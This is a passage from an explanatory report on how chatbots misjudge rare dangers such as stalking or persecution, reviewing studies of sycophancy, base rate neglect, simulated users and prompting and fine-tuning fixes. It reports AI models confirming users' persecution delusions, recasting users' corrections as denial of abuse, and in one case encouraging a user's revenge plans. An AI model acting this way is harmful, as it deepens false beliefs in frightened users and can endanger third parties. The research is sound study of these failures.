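Most of the tests so far scored a single answer, but someone who feels threatened is likely to describe what happened, read the reply, add another incident and ask again. A longer conversation gives the chatbot more chances to ask about missing facts, but also more chances to agree with her, and she may take each agreement as further evidence of the threat.

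### Fears that Claude confirmed

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, analysed 1,499,397 conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers drew the sample at random and, to protect privacy, had models read it instead of people. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and passed on 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated these from "none" to "severe" on several scales and described what happened in each. The researchers sorted the descriptions into clusters, and a model summarised each cluster.

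One scale measured reality distortion potential, which is how likely a conversation is to give the user false beliefs. A conversation could be rated severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) was rated severe. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 severe ones. These include spiritual, medical and scientific delusions as well as fears of persecution, so the share that involved a feared person must be smaller.

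Conversations in the persecution cluster typically lasted 30 to 50 exchanges or more. Users described social media activity, technical glitches, incidents at work and coincidences of timing. Using phrases such as "SMOKING GUN" and "this is stalking", Claude treated these as proof that relatives, colleagues, criminals or intelligence agencies were targeting the user. Users asked whether they were crazy, took each confirmation as proof, and moved on to more elaborate theories. Claude seldom questioned whether the theories were plausible.

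Base rate neglect could produce conversations like these. Glitches and coincidences happen to everyone, so they are weak evidence of persecution by an intelligence agency, which is very rare. But the logs don't include Claude's estimate of the danger before it heard the account, so it isn't possible to tell whether Claude neglected the base rate, overrated the evidence (for example, through the illusory pattern perception that other researchers have tested), or simply agreed with the user.

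### Counting rare conversations

A classifier that detects rare conversations has the same false positive problem as a scam detector. About 1,140 (roughly 1%) of the 110,233 conversations that passed the first screen received the severe rating. If Claude Opus gave that rating to 0.5% of the conversations that didn't warrant it, about 550 of the 1,140 would be false alarms.

The researchers compared the model's ratings with a person's on 50 conversations. Across all the scales, 74% of the ratings matched exactly and 96% were within one level. This agreement is respectable, but 50 conversations are far too few to measure a false positive rate of 0.5%. Even if the model made no false severe ratings in that sample, its false positive rate could be as high as 6%. The first screen also missed cases, discarding about 12% of the conversations that the full classifier rated moderate or severe in a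 separate test. The true figure could therefore be above or below 0.076%, and the researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used a Gemini model to label 391,562 messages from 19 users and the chatbots they talked to. The model flagged 133 messages in which a user seemed to express violent thoughts. Two researchers read all of them and confirmed 82, or 62%. The other 51 were false alarms. Given the size of the collection, the false positive rate was probably well under 0.1%, yet more than a third of the flags were wrong. For suicidal thoughts, the researchers confirmed 69 of 81 flagged messages.

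### Users who came to harm

Moore and colleagues recruited people whom chatbots had harmed, some through a survey and others through a support organisation. They left out chat logs that showed no sign of delusion. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained sycophancy, such as telling users that their ideas had grand significance.

That percentage can't show how often chatbots lead people into delusions, because everyone in the sample had already come to harm. It also doesn't show how often chatbots flatter users who come to no harm. Only part of the study is about feeling threatened. Three of the 19 users felt that someone was watching them, while nine had developed pseudoscientific theories and nine discussed whether the AI was sentient.

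The logs show how a false alarm could endanger other people. After users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot discouraged violence in 17% of cases and encouraged the thoughts in 33% (elsewhere, the study reports 17% for encouragement). One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wanted to kill people who worked there. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first and then take revenge if he still wanted to.

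### Which models resisted a scripted user

Simulated users let researchers present the same fear to many models. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 messages from a stressed, isolated man who slowly becomes psychotic, and sent one a day to each of 15 models. He first asks whether companies or governments might be tracking his data. By day 10 he asks whether coordinated efforts are targeting people like him, then starts to suspect that algorithms are shaping the views of his friends, colleagues and family.

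Four trained psychology students rated every reply. The table shows the day each model first treated the messages as a possible mental health problem and the day it first advised the man to step back from the chatbot.

| Model | Raised mental health | Advised stepping back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | never |
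| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 14 | never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 21 | 21 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 22 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 26 | never |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | never | never |

The Claude 4.5 models resisted earliest, but Sterna and colleagues think Haiku 4.5 resisted too soon. By day 3 the man had said that he was stressed, that adverts seemed to match his conversations, and that he had slept badly while thinking about being watched. He asked whether corporations could track people closely enough to influence their habits. Many healthy people worry about this, and psychosis is uncommon, so a model that infers illness from these messages may be neglecting a different base rate, that of psychosis.

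Each model had only one conversation, and the script had no version in which someone really was watching the man, so a model that treated every fear as a symptom would have looked very resistant.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, used another model to play the user, so that the user's messages could respond to the chatbot's. They took 14 opening prompts about conspiracy theories, psychosis or mania, and pseudoscience from an existing benchmark. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, using both the ordinary chat interface and the API, the connection software developers use.

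In the chat interface, ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as ChatGPT-5. ChatGPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn, and flattered users more than it challenged them. ChatGPT-4o advised users to seek outside help most often around the fourth turn and less often after that. ChatGPT-5 gave this advice increasingly often as the conversation went on, which is safer for a user whose fears are growing.

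The results can also go out of date quickly. When tested through the API in August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour. By October, the ratio had reversed under the same model name. Neither audit collected probability estimates, so even a model that resisted may have misjudged how common the feared danger was.

### Agreement as a rival explanation

Perhaps the chatbots confirmed these fears simply because the users held them, and would have done so no matter how common the danger was. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues that supports this explanation. The 11 models it tested were on average 49% more likely than people to affirm the user's position. This figure is relative, so if people affirmed 40% of users, the models would affirm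 about 60%.

Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Cheng and colleagues chose posts where most commenters had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models still endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. One poster had left rubbish in a park that had no bins. Base rate neglect can't explain why a model would endorse littering, because the question isn't about how likely something is.

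Models' tendency to agree with users can't explain everything either. In Li and Rui's experiment with the professor called Jason, the models neglected the stated base rate although no user had offered an opinion. So models can both defer to users and neglect base rates, and it's unclear how much each error contributes when a frightened person asks for advice.

In its cluster about spouses, *Who's in Charge?* describes some users who corrected Claude's account of their marriage or expressed mixed feelings. Claude typically reinterpreted these responses as signs that the users were minimising abuse. A purely sycophantic model would have agreed with the correction. According to the study, its summaries were not always faithful to the conversations, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

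Claude's reinterpretation also breaks a rule of probability. If a complaint about a partner raises the probability of abuse, the absence of that complaint must lower it at least slightly, just as a negative test result lowers the probability of disease. Anyone who counts both as signs of abuse would reach the same conclusion whatever the user said.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to measure sycophancy separately from reasonable updating. An opinion can be evidence, so a model that changes its estimate after hearing one isn't necessarily sycophantic. They asked models for the probability of an outcome in three versions of the same prompt. The first version contained evidence but no opinion, the second added that a named person believed the outcome would occur, and the third replaced that person's name with "I". They counted any additional shift from the second version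 to the third as sycophancy, because only the source of the opinion had changed.

Some models raised their estimates much more than others when the user, rather than someone else, held the belief. When asked directly for a percentage, Claude Haiku 4.5 multiplied the odds by about 1.07 on average, GPT-4o mini by 1.08 and the very small Llama 3.2 1B by 3.2. An estimate of 20% when someone else held the belief would rise to about 21% for the first two models and 44% for the third. Most of GPT-4o mini's total shift came from hearing that anyone held the belief.

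An effect as small as Claude Haiku's would not turn an estimate of 3% into near certainty. But the experiment tested a single statement of belief, while the users in the persecution cluster repeated theirs over dozens of exchanges. The tasks were also quite different, since models predicted how conversations would end and judged whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable.

Atwell and colleagues also used each model's own prior and likelihoods to calculate what its posterior should have been. When a model's estimate was already too high and the user's opinion pushed it higher, the error necessarily grew, so only the size of the increase is informative. In the cases where the model had overestimated, the typical error grew by about 3 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 21 for Llama 3.2 3B. A model that neglects a low base rate tends to start too high, so agreeing with a frightened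 user would make its estimate worse. When a model's estimate was too low, the user's opinion usually moved it closer to the right answer by accident.

BASIL's comparison would need to change before anyone could use it for personal danger. A woman usually knows more about her partner than a stranger does, including things she hasn't written down, so her opinion deserves more weight. Some of the shift that BASIL counts as sycophancy would be reasonable here. A fairer comparison would attribute the opinion to someone who knows the relationship equally well.

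Users may reward agreement even when it misleads them. In Anthropic's feedback data from Claude users, conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential were rated positively more often than average. However, when the researchers used one of Anthropic's reward models to choose among 32 candidate replies, the share of replies that encouraged users to give up their own judgement hardly changed. The reward model evidently did not favour such replies, but it did not filter them out either.

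### Counting the same account many times

Suppose the woman with the jealous partner tells a chatbot her story, and the chatbot says it sounds like abuse. She asks again in different words and gets the same answer. If each reply depends only on what she wrote, the reply would be the same whether or not she is in danger, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and she should not change her estimate.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who believes a sycophantic chatbot is impartial. In each round, the user states an opinion and the chatbot reports a fact. An impartial chatbot picks a fact at random, which supports the true answer with probability 3/5 and the false one with probability 2/5. A user who trusts the chatbot therefore multiplies the odds of an answer by 1.5 after each fact that supports it.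 A sycophantic chatbot instead picks or invents a fact that supports whatever the user has just said.

In the worked case with a 1% base rate, the woman's account justified a probability of 7.5% (odds of 8 to 99). The next table shows her estimate if every reply confirms her fear. In the middle column, she voices the fear each time and knows that the chatbot automatically agrees in 60% of its replies and impartially reports a new fact in the rest. The probability of a confirmation is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 if the danger is real and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76 if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1.

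| Confirming replies | She thinks the chatbot is impartial | She allows for 60% automatic agreement | Replies only repeat her account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 38% | 12% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% | 7.5% |
| 20 | 99.6% | 37% | 7.5% |

The 60% is plausible, since Chandra and colleagues cite estimates of 50% to 70% for leading models. In the left-hand column, she applies Bayes' rule correctly at every step and still becomes almost certain, because she is wrong about where the replies come from. Asking a second chatbot wouldn't help much if it also worked only from her account. Some users in another cluster of *Who's in Charge?* cited answers from several AI systems as evidence for their beliefs.

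Reassurance can mislead in the same way. If the right estimate is 67%, the odds are 2 to 1. Wrongly dividing those odds by 1.5 for each of five replies of "it's probably nothing" would reduce the estimate to 21%. *Who's in Charge?* describes users who repeatedly asked the same question, including about their relationships, even though the answers stayed the same.

The chatbot may make this mistake too, because its earlier replies are part of the text it works from. Once it has written "this is stalking", it may treat that as an established fact when it reads about the next coincidence. Most of the reality distortion clusters escalated during the conversation, although the user's growing certainty could also explain that.

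Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, and counted how often users became at least 99% certain of something false. Half did when the chatbot always agreed with them. Restricting the chatbot to true facts made this less common but did not prevent it, because the chatbot could still select facts that supported what the user believed. A real chatbot could mislead a frightened person with accurate statistics about stalking victims if it never mentioned how often the same signs appear in harmless cases.

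Simulated users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic did better, but some still became certain of something false. Moderate sycophancy was more dangerous for them than extreme sycophancy, which they could detect. All the users began with 50% confidence in the truth. When the researchers raised this starting confidence, fewer became certain of something false, so keeping a low base rate in mind would give a user some protection.

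### When the fear may be justified

It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript whether the danger was real. The persecution cluster includes fears about relatives and colleagues as well as intelligence agencies, and these have very different base rates. Ordinary stalking is not rare, and a real victim might also describe odd messages, glitches and repeated coincidences, so some users whom Claude told "this is stalking" may have had a stalker.

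The rating instructions for *Who's in Charge?* also make it hard to separate a bad estimate from cautious advice. In one example of a severe case, a user thinks their husband is a narcissist and a poisoner. Without verifying anything, the chatbot calls the concerns "very serious" and encourages the user to leave immediately. It would be a mistake to treat the poisoning as established, but even a small chance of it could justify staying somewhere else and seeing a doctor, so the urgent advice may be right even if the chatbot is too certain.

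In another example from the instructions, a user with headaches fears a brain tumour. The chatbot says that headaches have many causes and that tumours are a less common one, and it strongly recommends seeing a doctor. This reply gets the best rating, and it uses the base rate without dismissing the user.

Some users clearly described serious danger. One cluster included people who disclosed ongoing domestic violence, strangulation and unsafe homes. A chatbot that avoided sycophancy by doubting every account could seriously harm these users. Prakash and colleagues tested models' advice for survivors and found that models already make mistakes in that direction.

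Many people seem to act on one-sided advice without checking it. In *Who's in Charge?*, 0.048% of conversations contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and some of these users sent confrontational messages or ended relationships. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it would miss anyone who later acted on the belief or realised it was false.

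Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of sycophantic advice in experiments with more than 2,400 participants. According to Scientific American, people who received it became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. In an ordinary quarrel, that could damage a good relationship, but a woman who blames herself for her partner's violence may need to hear that she has nothing to apologise for.

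## Changing the prompt

Rewording the prompt is the easiest way to address base rate neglect, because users and developers can do it without retraining the model. The new wording can range from a request for a calculation to instructions for every step of the judgement. Most of the evidence comes from problems that already include the numbers, and current models need the least help with those.

### Asking for a calculation

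In the Jason test, models read what share of the professors were computer scientists and then had to "indicate" a probability. They mostly followed the stereotype. Li and Rui found that replacing "indicate" with "compute", or "probability" with "posterior probability" or just "posterior", could reverse the bias. Each change made the models work through Bayes' rule step by step. The changes added no information, so the models had already been able to use the base rate.

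However, the calculation also needs a likelihood ratio, and the models had to invent one for Jason's description. Asking a model to calculate the probability makes it use the base rate, but the answer can still be wrong if the model overestimates how strong the description is as evidence.

Rewording the prompt helped much less in the case of Adam, the student with a deep love for animals, because the model had to supply the base rate of each field itself. Li and Rui wrote four prompts that increasingly emphasized Bayes' rule. GPT-4o mentioned the rule but still judged Adam by his resemblance to students in each field. It did the calculation only with the last prompt, and the prior it used was too high. A worried user's question is more like Adam's case than Jason's, since it seldom includes a base rate.

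### Supplying the base rate

Li and Rui recommend putting base rates in the prompt so the model doesn't have to recall them. The Jason test results suggest also telling the model to calculate with the rate, because the models tested underused a rate they were given. A user could get the rate from an official survey, and a developer could add it automatically through retrieval, which already helps scam detectors. Even a hint without figures may have some effect, as in the radiology experiment, where the same cases were described as coming from a quiz or a clinic.

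Any error in the base rate supplied in the prompt carries over into the answer. If the prior odds are four times too high, the posterior odds will be too. In the CDC figures, the stalking rate for US women is 6.9% for a single year and 22.5% for a lifetime. Suppose a woman wants to know whether she was stalked in the past year, and her account has a likelihood ratio of 8. The one-year rate gives a probability of 37%, while the lifetime rate gives 70%. Because both rates come from the CDC, the wrong one would look just as trustworthy.

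Including a rate for the general population could make the model underestimate the danger, since that rate is probably too low for people who ask about it. The prompt should therefore specify the population and period the rate covers, and allow the model to use a different group if it gives a reason.

The same probability can also lead to different advice depending on whether the prompt states it as a 10% chance of harm or a 90% chance of safety. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested models on invented high-stakes scenarios that presented equal probabilities as gains or as losses. The wording often moved a recommendation into or out of "uncertain", though it rarely turned a yes into a no. When the prompt stated both probabilities, the disagreement fell to about the level seen when a model answers an identical prompt twice. This made the advice more consistent but not necessarily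 better. A prompt can state both sides of a base rate in a few extra words, as in "of 100 such people, 10 have a stalker and 90 do not".

### Natural frequencies

People solve Bayesian problems more easily when the numbers are given as counts of cases, as Hoffrage and Gigerenzer found with physicians. The benefit depends heavily on wording. Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024), in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, ran seven experiments with 4,909 adults on medical screening problems. In one problem, 15 of 10,000 pregnant women are carrying a child with Down syndrome. A test is positive for 12 of those 15 women and for 799 of the other 9,985. A woman with a positive result therefore has a 12 in 811 chance, or about 1.5%, of carrying a child with the syndrome.

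The standard wording from earlier research stated that a false positive was still possible and then gave the figure for "such women". The improved wording introduced the false positives with "In addition to those 12 women", a cue to add the two groups. It also named the group next to each number and used simpler sentences. Natural frequencies produced more correct answers than probabilities only with the improved wording. Sirota and colleagues also cite a study in which no midwives solved a screening problem, and another in which almost 90% of highly numerate students solved a short problem about red and green apples.

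The evidence that natural frequencies help language models is much weaker. Araya (2025), in *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases*, gave a children's puzzle to Gemini Flash 2.0, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. A hidden card is next to a cat 90% of the time. The cat lies 20% of the time when the card is there and 10% when it isn't. The cat says the card is not next to it. In 100 such games, the cat would say this 27 times, 18 times as a lie and 9 times truthfully, so the probability that the card is next to the cat is 67%.

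None of the models used natural frequencies until Araya told them to. All three then chose the right hiding place, but only o3-mini calculated the probability correctly, and it had solved the problem with percentages before counting cases. Gemini mostly argued without calculating, and DeepSeek kept returning to percentages and arrived at 50%. Before the instruction, DeepSeek had chosen correctly, o3-mini had chosen wrongly, and Gemini had chosen correctly once and wrongly once. With only one or two runs per model, the improvement could easily be chance, so the study doesn't show that natural frequencies make these models more accurate.

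When a problem states all the numbers, current models have almost no room to improve. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested models on new problems with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%, each presented as percentages and as counts out of 10,000. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash used the base rate in full in both formats. With percentages, their average error was less than 0.003 percentage points. Even the small Qwen3-8B was off by about 0.02 points.

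Each of these problems was about a random person with a positive result, with no vivid details that could skew the models' answers. We therefore can't tell from them whether counts would help when a prompt describes a frightening partner.

In a later experiment with four weaker models, Jhang found that the models repeated a number from the problem in 31% of cases when the problem used percentages, but in 5% when it used counts. This is a possible advantage of counts, but it may only mean that the models had fewer numbers to copy, because a count in the hundreds can't be an answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

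Natural frequencies may be more useful in the model's reply than in its prompt. A user can check "of 107 people who show this sign, 8 are in danger" more easily than a percentage alone, especially if the reply clearly describes both groups.

### Prompts modelled on expert judgement

Experts often make decisions by recognising a familiar situation and imagining how the usual response would turn out. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice Using Prompts*, based two prompts on theories of this sort of judgement. The first asked the model whether a patient's symptoms matched a typical case, what people usually did in such a case, and whether that would work for this patient. The second asked it to form an interpretation, look for facts that didn't fit, and compare alternatives.

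They tested these prompts and a plain one on ten ChatGPT models, using 45 questions that patients had posted online. Two doctors had judged that 13 of the patients needed only self-care, 30 needed an ordinary appointment and two needed emergency care. Each model answered every question ten times with each prompt.

| Correct answers | Plain prompt | Typical-case prompt | Alternatives prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
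| Self-care | 13.4% | 29.8% | 24.6% |
| Ordinary appointment | 82.5% | 82.0% | 82.8% |
| All 45 cases | 63.3% | 67.6% | 66.7% |

Telling everyone to book an ordinary appointment would have been right in 30 of the 45 cases (66.7%), so the overall scores are unimpressive. The improvement on self-care is more relevant here because it reduced false alarms. Overestimates of urgency made up 88% of all the models' errors.

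With the plain prompt, the models identified both emergencies every time. With the expert-judgement prompts, they missed an emergency in six of 400 answers. Four of those six came from GPT-4.1 with the alternatives prompt. Two emergency cases are far too few to estimate the risk, and a few missed emergencies could do more harm than many unnecessary appointments.

Some of the improvement may come from a general drop in caution. With the typical-case prompt, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0% to 44% on self-care cases but fell from 90% to 83% on cases that needed an ordinary appointment. Neither prompt helped GPT-5.2, which recommended self-care in at most 3% of the cases that called for it. Kopka and Feufel suggest that this version may have a tendency to recommend professional care that prompting doesn't change. A prompt that works on one version of a model therefore needs retesting on the next.

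The typical-case prompt could backfire on questions about personal danger, because it has the model judge by resemblance. Comparing a patient who has a minor symptom with a typical case is reassuring, since the typical patient recovers without treatment. But the typical jealous partner in a model's training text may well be an abuser, so the same kind of comparison could lead the model to overestimate the danger. The alternatives prompt looks safer because it makes the model consider other explanations, but nobody appears to have tested either prompt on accounts of abuse or stalking.

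### Asking for several estimates

People's judgements can improve when they make more than one estimate and average them. Jhang tested a similar method on models by asking for five estimates in one reply, each weighted by how likely the model thought it was. One item described a keen birdwatcher and asked how likely it was that he drove a lorry for a living and belonged to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% when asked for a single estimate. When asked for five, it gave estimates from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%.

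The method made weaker models worse at Bayesian problems. Jhang compared four prompts on Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 and Spark X2.6, with these average errors:

| What the prompt asked for | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 |
| Step-by-step arithmetic | 0.76 |
| Several estimates without weights | 7.75 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 |

When Jhang ignored the weights in the last group of replies and took a simple average, the error changed by only 0.05 points, so the averaging was not the cause. The request for weights must have made the estimates themselves worse, but the experiment doesn't show why. The models may have written down candidate answers when they should have been calculating.

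Stronger models were less affected. Claude Sonnet 5.5's error on the fully specified problems rose from almost zero to about one point, while GPT-6.1 Sol stayed almost perfect. In a larger experiment on four models, giving a single estimate before the list of five had no reliable benefit, although a small pilot had suggested that it helps.

*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), an earlier study by the same author, found that asking for five estimates reduced the share of extreme answers (at most 5% or at least 95%) by 11 to 37 percentage points in the three models tested. For a rare danger, an answer below 5% is often correct, so a drop in extreme answers doesn't necessarily mean less overconfidence. Averaging can also push a low estimate up, because probabilities can't go below zero. For example, five equally weighted estimates of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 10% average 3.3%, although the median is 2%.

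When a model gives five estimates in one reply, the earlier estimates can influence the later ones. Asking the same question in five separate conversations shows how much the answer varies from run to run, but any systematic neglect of the base rate would affect all five answers.

### Telling the model to be conservative

A developer worried about false alarms might tell the model to raise an alarm only when the evidence is clear. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, tested an instruction of this kind on 15 open-weight models. They used pairs of clinical notes that differed by one sentence, only one of which contained a medical error. Each model classified one note at a time as containing an error or not. A conservative version of the prompt included an instruction to prefer "no error" when the evidence was ambiguous.

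The conservative prompt reversed the bias of seven of the 15 models on at least one of the four test sets. These models flagged at least 60% of the notes with the neutral prompt and fewer than 40% with the conservative one, so they raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors. On evenly balanced notes, random guessing would get both notes in a pair right 25% of the time, and at least 13 of the models did worse than that with either prompt. GPT-5 mini, which Zhang and Beheshti tried on one set, got both right 42% of the time.

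Telling a model to be more cautious about raising alarms doesn't by itself help it distinguish real problems from false ones. Averaged over both prompts, the smallest Gemma model flagged 94.2% of the notes with errors and 92.8% of those without, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of about 1.02. If a stricter instruction cut both rates to 30%, the model would flag far fewer notes, but its flags would be no more informative. Similarly, telling a chatbot not to be alarmist about relationships could lower its estimates of danger as much for dangerous partners as for harmless ones.

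A conservative instruction is more promising when a model already ranks cases well and only sets its threshold in the wrong place, like the chatbots in the psychiatric triage study. A developer has to measure both false alarms and missed dangers to know whether a model fits this description.

In their published guidance, developers ask models to be accurate, which is a better aim than general caution. Anthropic asks Claude to hold calibrated uncertainty in the constitution it published in January 2026. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI asks them to express uncertainty and avoid sycophancy. A model that follows such guidance still needs a reasonable base rate to judge a rare danger accurately.

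### A worked prompt

The following prompt is an untested illustration for an ambiguous worry about stalking. Anyone in immediate danger should call the emergency services instead of working through it.

> A man from my evening class has been on my bus home four times in the past three weeks. He has also looked at my work profile online twice. He has never threatened me or contacted me outside class. How likely is it that he is stalking me?
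>
> 1. Before you consider these details, choose the group of people whose rate of stalking is the best starting point for me. Say whom the rate covers and over what period. Give a low and a high figure, and tell me which parts are guesses.
> 2. List the innocent explanations. Ask me for any fact that would make one of them much more or less likely.
> 3. Estimate how many times more likely these events, taken together, would be if he were stalking me than if he were not. Do not count two events separately if they could have the same innocent cause.
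> 4. Compute the probability for the low and high figures, showing each step. Give the results as counts of people, including how many are not being stalked.
> 5. Then, separately, tell me which precautions are worth taking. Consider what I would lose by taking each one if he is harmless, and whether it could put me at more risk if he is not. Do not change the probability to fit the advice.

Suppose the model starts with a range of 1% to 10%. If the man lives along the bus route, the events might be only twice as likely with stalking as without it. If he has no reason to be on that bus, they might be 20 times as likely. (All of these numbers are invented.)

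| | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| He lives along the route | 2% | 18% |
| He has no reason to be on the bus | 17% | 69% |

The most useful reply may therefore be to ask where he lives. Precautions such as writing down the dates and telling a friend don't have to wait for the answer, because they have little downside at any of these probabilities. But confronting him would probably be unfair at 2% and could be dangerous at 69%.

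The prompt asks for the starting rate before it turns to the details because GPT-4o gave a higher prior for Adam's field when it had read his description. This order may not be enough, since the model can see the whole prompt before it writes anything. Asking for the starting rate in a separate conversation that doesn't mention the man would be safer.

The most similar prompt tested so far had mixed results. Jhang asked models to write a prior, a shift for the evidence and a final estimate, on problems that stated all the numbers. Compared with asking for one estimate, this cut Nemotron 3.5's average error from 24 percentage points to 17, but raised GPT-4o mini's from 16 to 25 and Gemma 4's from 11 to 15. None of those models was using extended reasoning. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b was nearly perfect with either prompt, although it sometimes failed to finish the longer format. The worked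 prompt calls for the full calculation because step-by-step arithmetic did much better in Jhang's other experiment. However, the model would still have to guess the likelihood ratios.

Few frightened people would write such a prompt, so a developer would have to build the steps into the chatbot's standing instructions. The developer should first test that the estimates change by the right amount when the stated base rate changes. The test should also include accounts of obvious stalking, in case the list of innocent explanations makes the model underestimate real danger.

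## Changing the training or the system

Instead of relying on a prompt to work in every conversation, developers can retrain the model to weigh evidence better whatever the user writes, or have a separate program do the arithmetic. Researchers have tried both, but with flights, short texts and diseases rather than personal dangers.

### Learning from an ideal reasoner's guesses

Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task, normally ones that show the right answers. In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to imitate the guesses of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, including the wrong ones.

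The task was to recommend flights to a simulated user. In each of five rounds, the assistant saw three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommended one. It then learned which flight the user preferred. The user's preferences stayed the same in every round. They gave each of the four features one of five weights, so there were at most 625 possible sets of preferences.

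The ideal reasoner is a program that starts with a prior probability for every combination of preferences. After each round, it uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities based on the user's choice. It scores each flight under every combination, weights the scores by the combinations' probabilities, and recommends the flight with the highest average. By the fifth round, it chooses the user's favourite 81% of the time. It often can't identify the user's preferences exactly, because four choices may fit several combinations.

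The model is trained to imitate the reasoner's guesses even when they are wrong. This probably helps because the right answer often depends on preferences that nobody could yet have inferred. Training on right answers would then reward lucky guesses and penalise sound ones, whereas the reasoner's guesses depend only on the evidence so far.

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared two fine-tuned versions of the small model Gemma 2 9B. The Bayes-taught version, trained on an ideal reasoner's recommendations, agreed with that reasoner 84% of the time. The version trained on right answers agreed 69% of the time, and the original model's agreement was close to the one-third expected by chance. This measure favours the Bayes-taught version because it tests agreement with the reasoner that version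 was trained on. However, Qiu and colleagues found that Bayes-taught models were also better at choosing the flight the user wanted, and that the improvement carried over to hotels and online shopping.

The flight task doesn't test base rate neglect directly. Tsvilodub and colleagues changed the order of the evidence and made some of the user's choices random, but they didn't change how common each preference was among users. A model could do well on all their tests and still ignore a statement that 2% of messages are scams.

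Training a model to imitate an ideal reasoner's best guesses would also backfire when a danger is rare. In the worked case with a 1% base rate, the probability of danger after seeing the sign is 7.5%, so the reasoner's best guess is "harmless". A model trained on such guesses could learn to output "harmless" every time. The training data would have to contain the reasoner's probabilities instead.

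### Looking for beliefs inside the model

A model could copy the reasoner's recommendations without keeping track of the user's preferences. To test for this, Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for "beliefs", their term for probabilities that a researcher can recover from the model's internal numbers. They trained linear probes, which are simple statistical tools, to estimate how likely each preference was from those numbers.

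The probes worked on both fine-tuned models, from about the middle of the network onwards. The probabilities they recovered from the Bayes-taught model were closer to the ideal reasoner's. But a probe shows only that the information is present, and a model might produce its answer without using it.

The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs directly. For each feature, they averaged the model's internal numbers over the 500 training conversations in which the ideal reasoner was most confident that the user liked it, and did the same for dislike. They then blended one of these averages into the model's internal numbers during a new conversation and checked whether its recommendation changed when the ideal reasoner's would have changed and stayed the same otherwise. A model that never changed its recommendation would score 50%.

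The Bayes-taught model scored 77% and the answer-taught model 52%. Blending in random numbers of the same size barely changed the recommendations, so the Bayes-taught model was responding to the inserted belief, not just to the disturbance.

Next, the researchers swapped the two models' beliefs. The answer-taught model's score rose from 52% to 61% with the Bayes-taught model's beliefs, while the Bayes-taught model's score fell from 77% to 61% with the answer-taught model's beliefs. Better beliefs therefore explain only part of the difference. The answer-taught model also made less use of the beliefs it had.

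In a final test, a program calculated the recommendation from beliefs extracted from each model. Agreement with the ideal reasoner rose by two percentage points for the Bayes-taught model, to 86%, and by nine points for the answer-taught model, to 78%. The answer-taught model contained useful information that its own answers didn't reflect. Something similar may have happened when GPT-4o gave a low figure for the share of students in veterinary science and then judged Adam by resemblance. An outside calculation might help in such cases.

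### Training for finer probabilities

Developers can also train a model to state probabilities directly. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Always Tell Me The Odds*, trained models to estimate how probable a statement is, given a short text. They argue that language models' estimates are usually coarse and favour common numbers. Their models, trained on a mixture of human and synthetic data, estimated conditional probabilities better than earlier prompting and fine-tuning methods.

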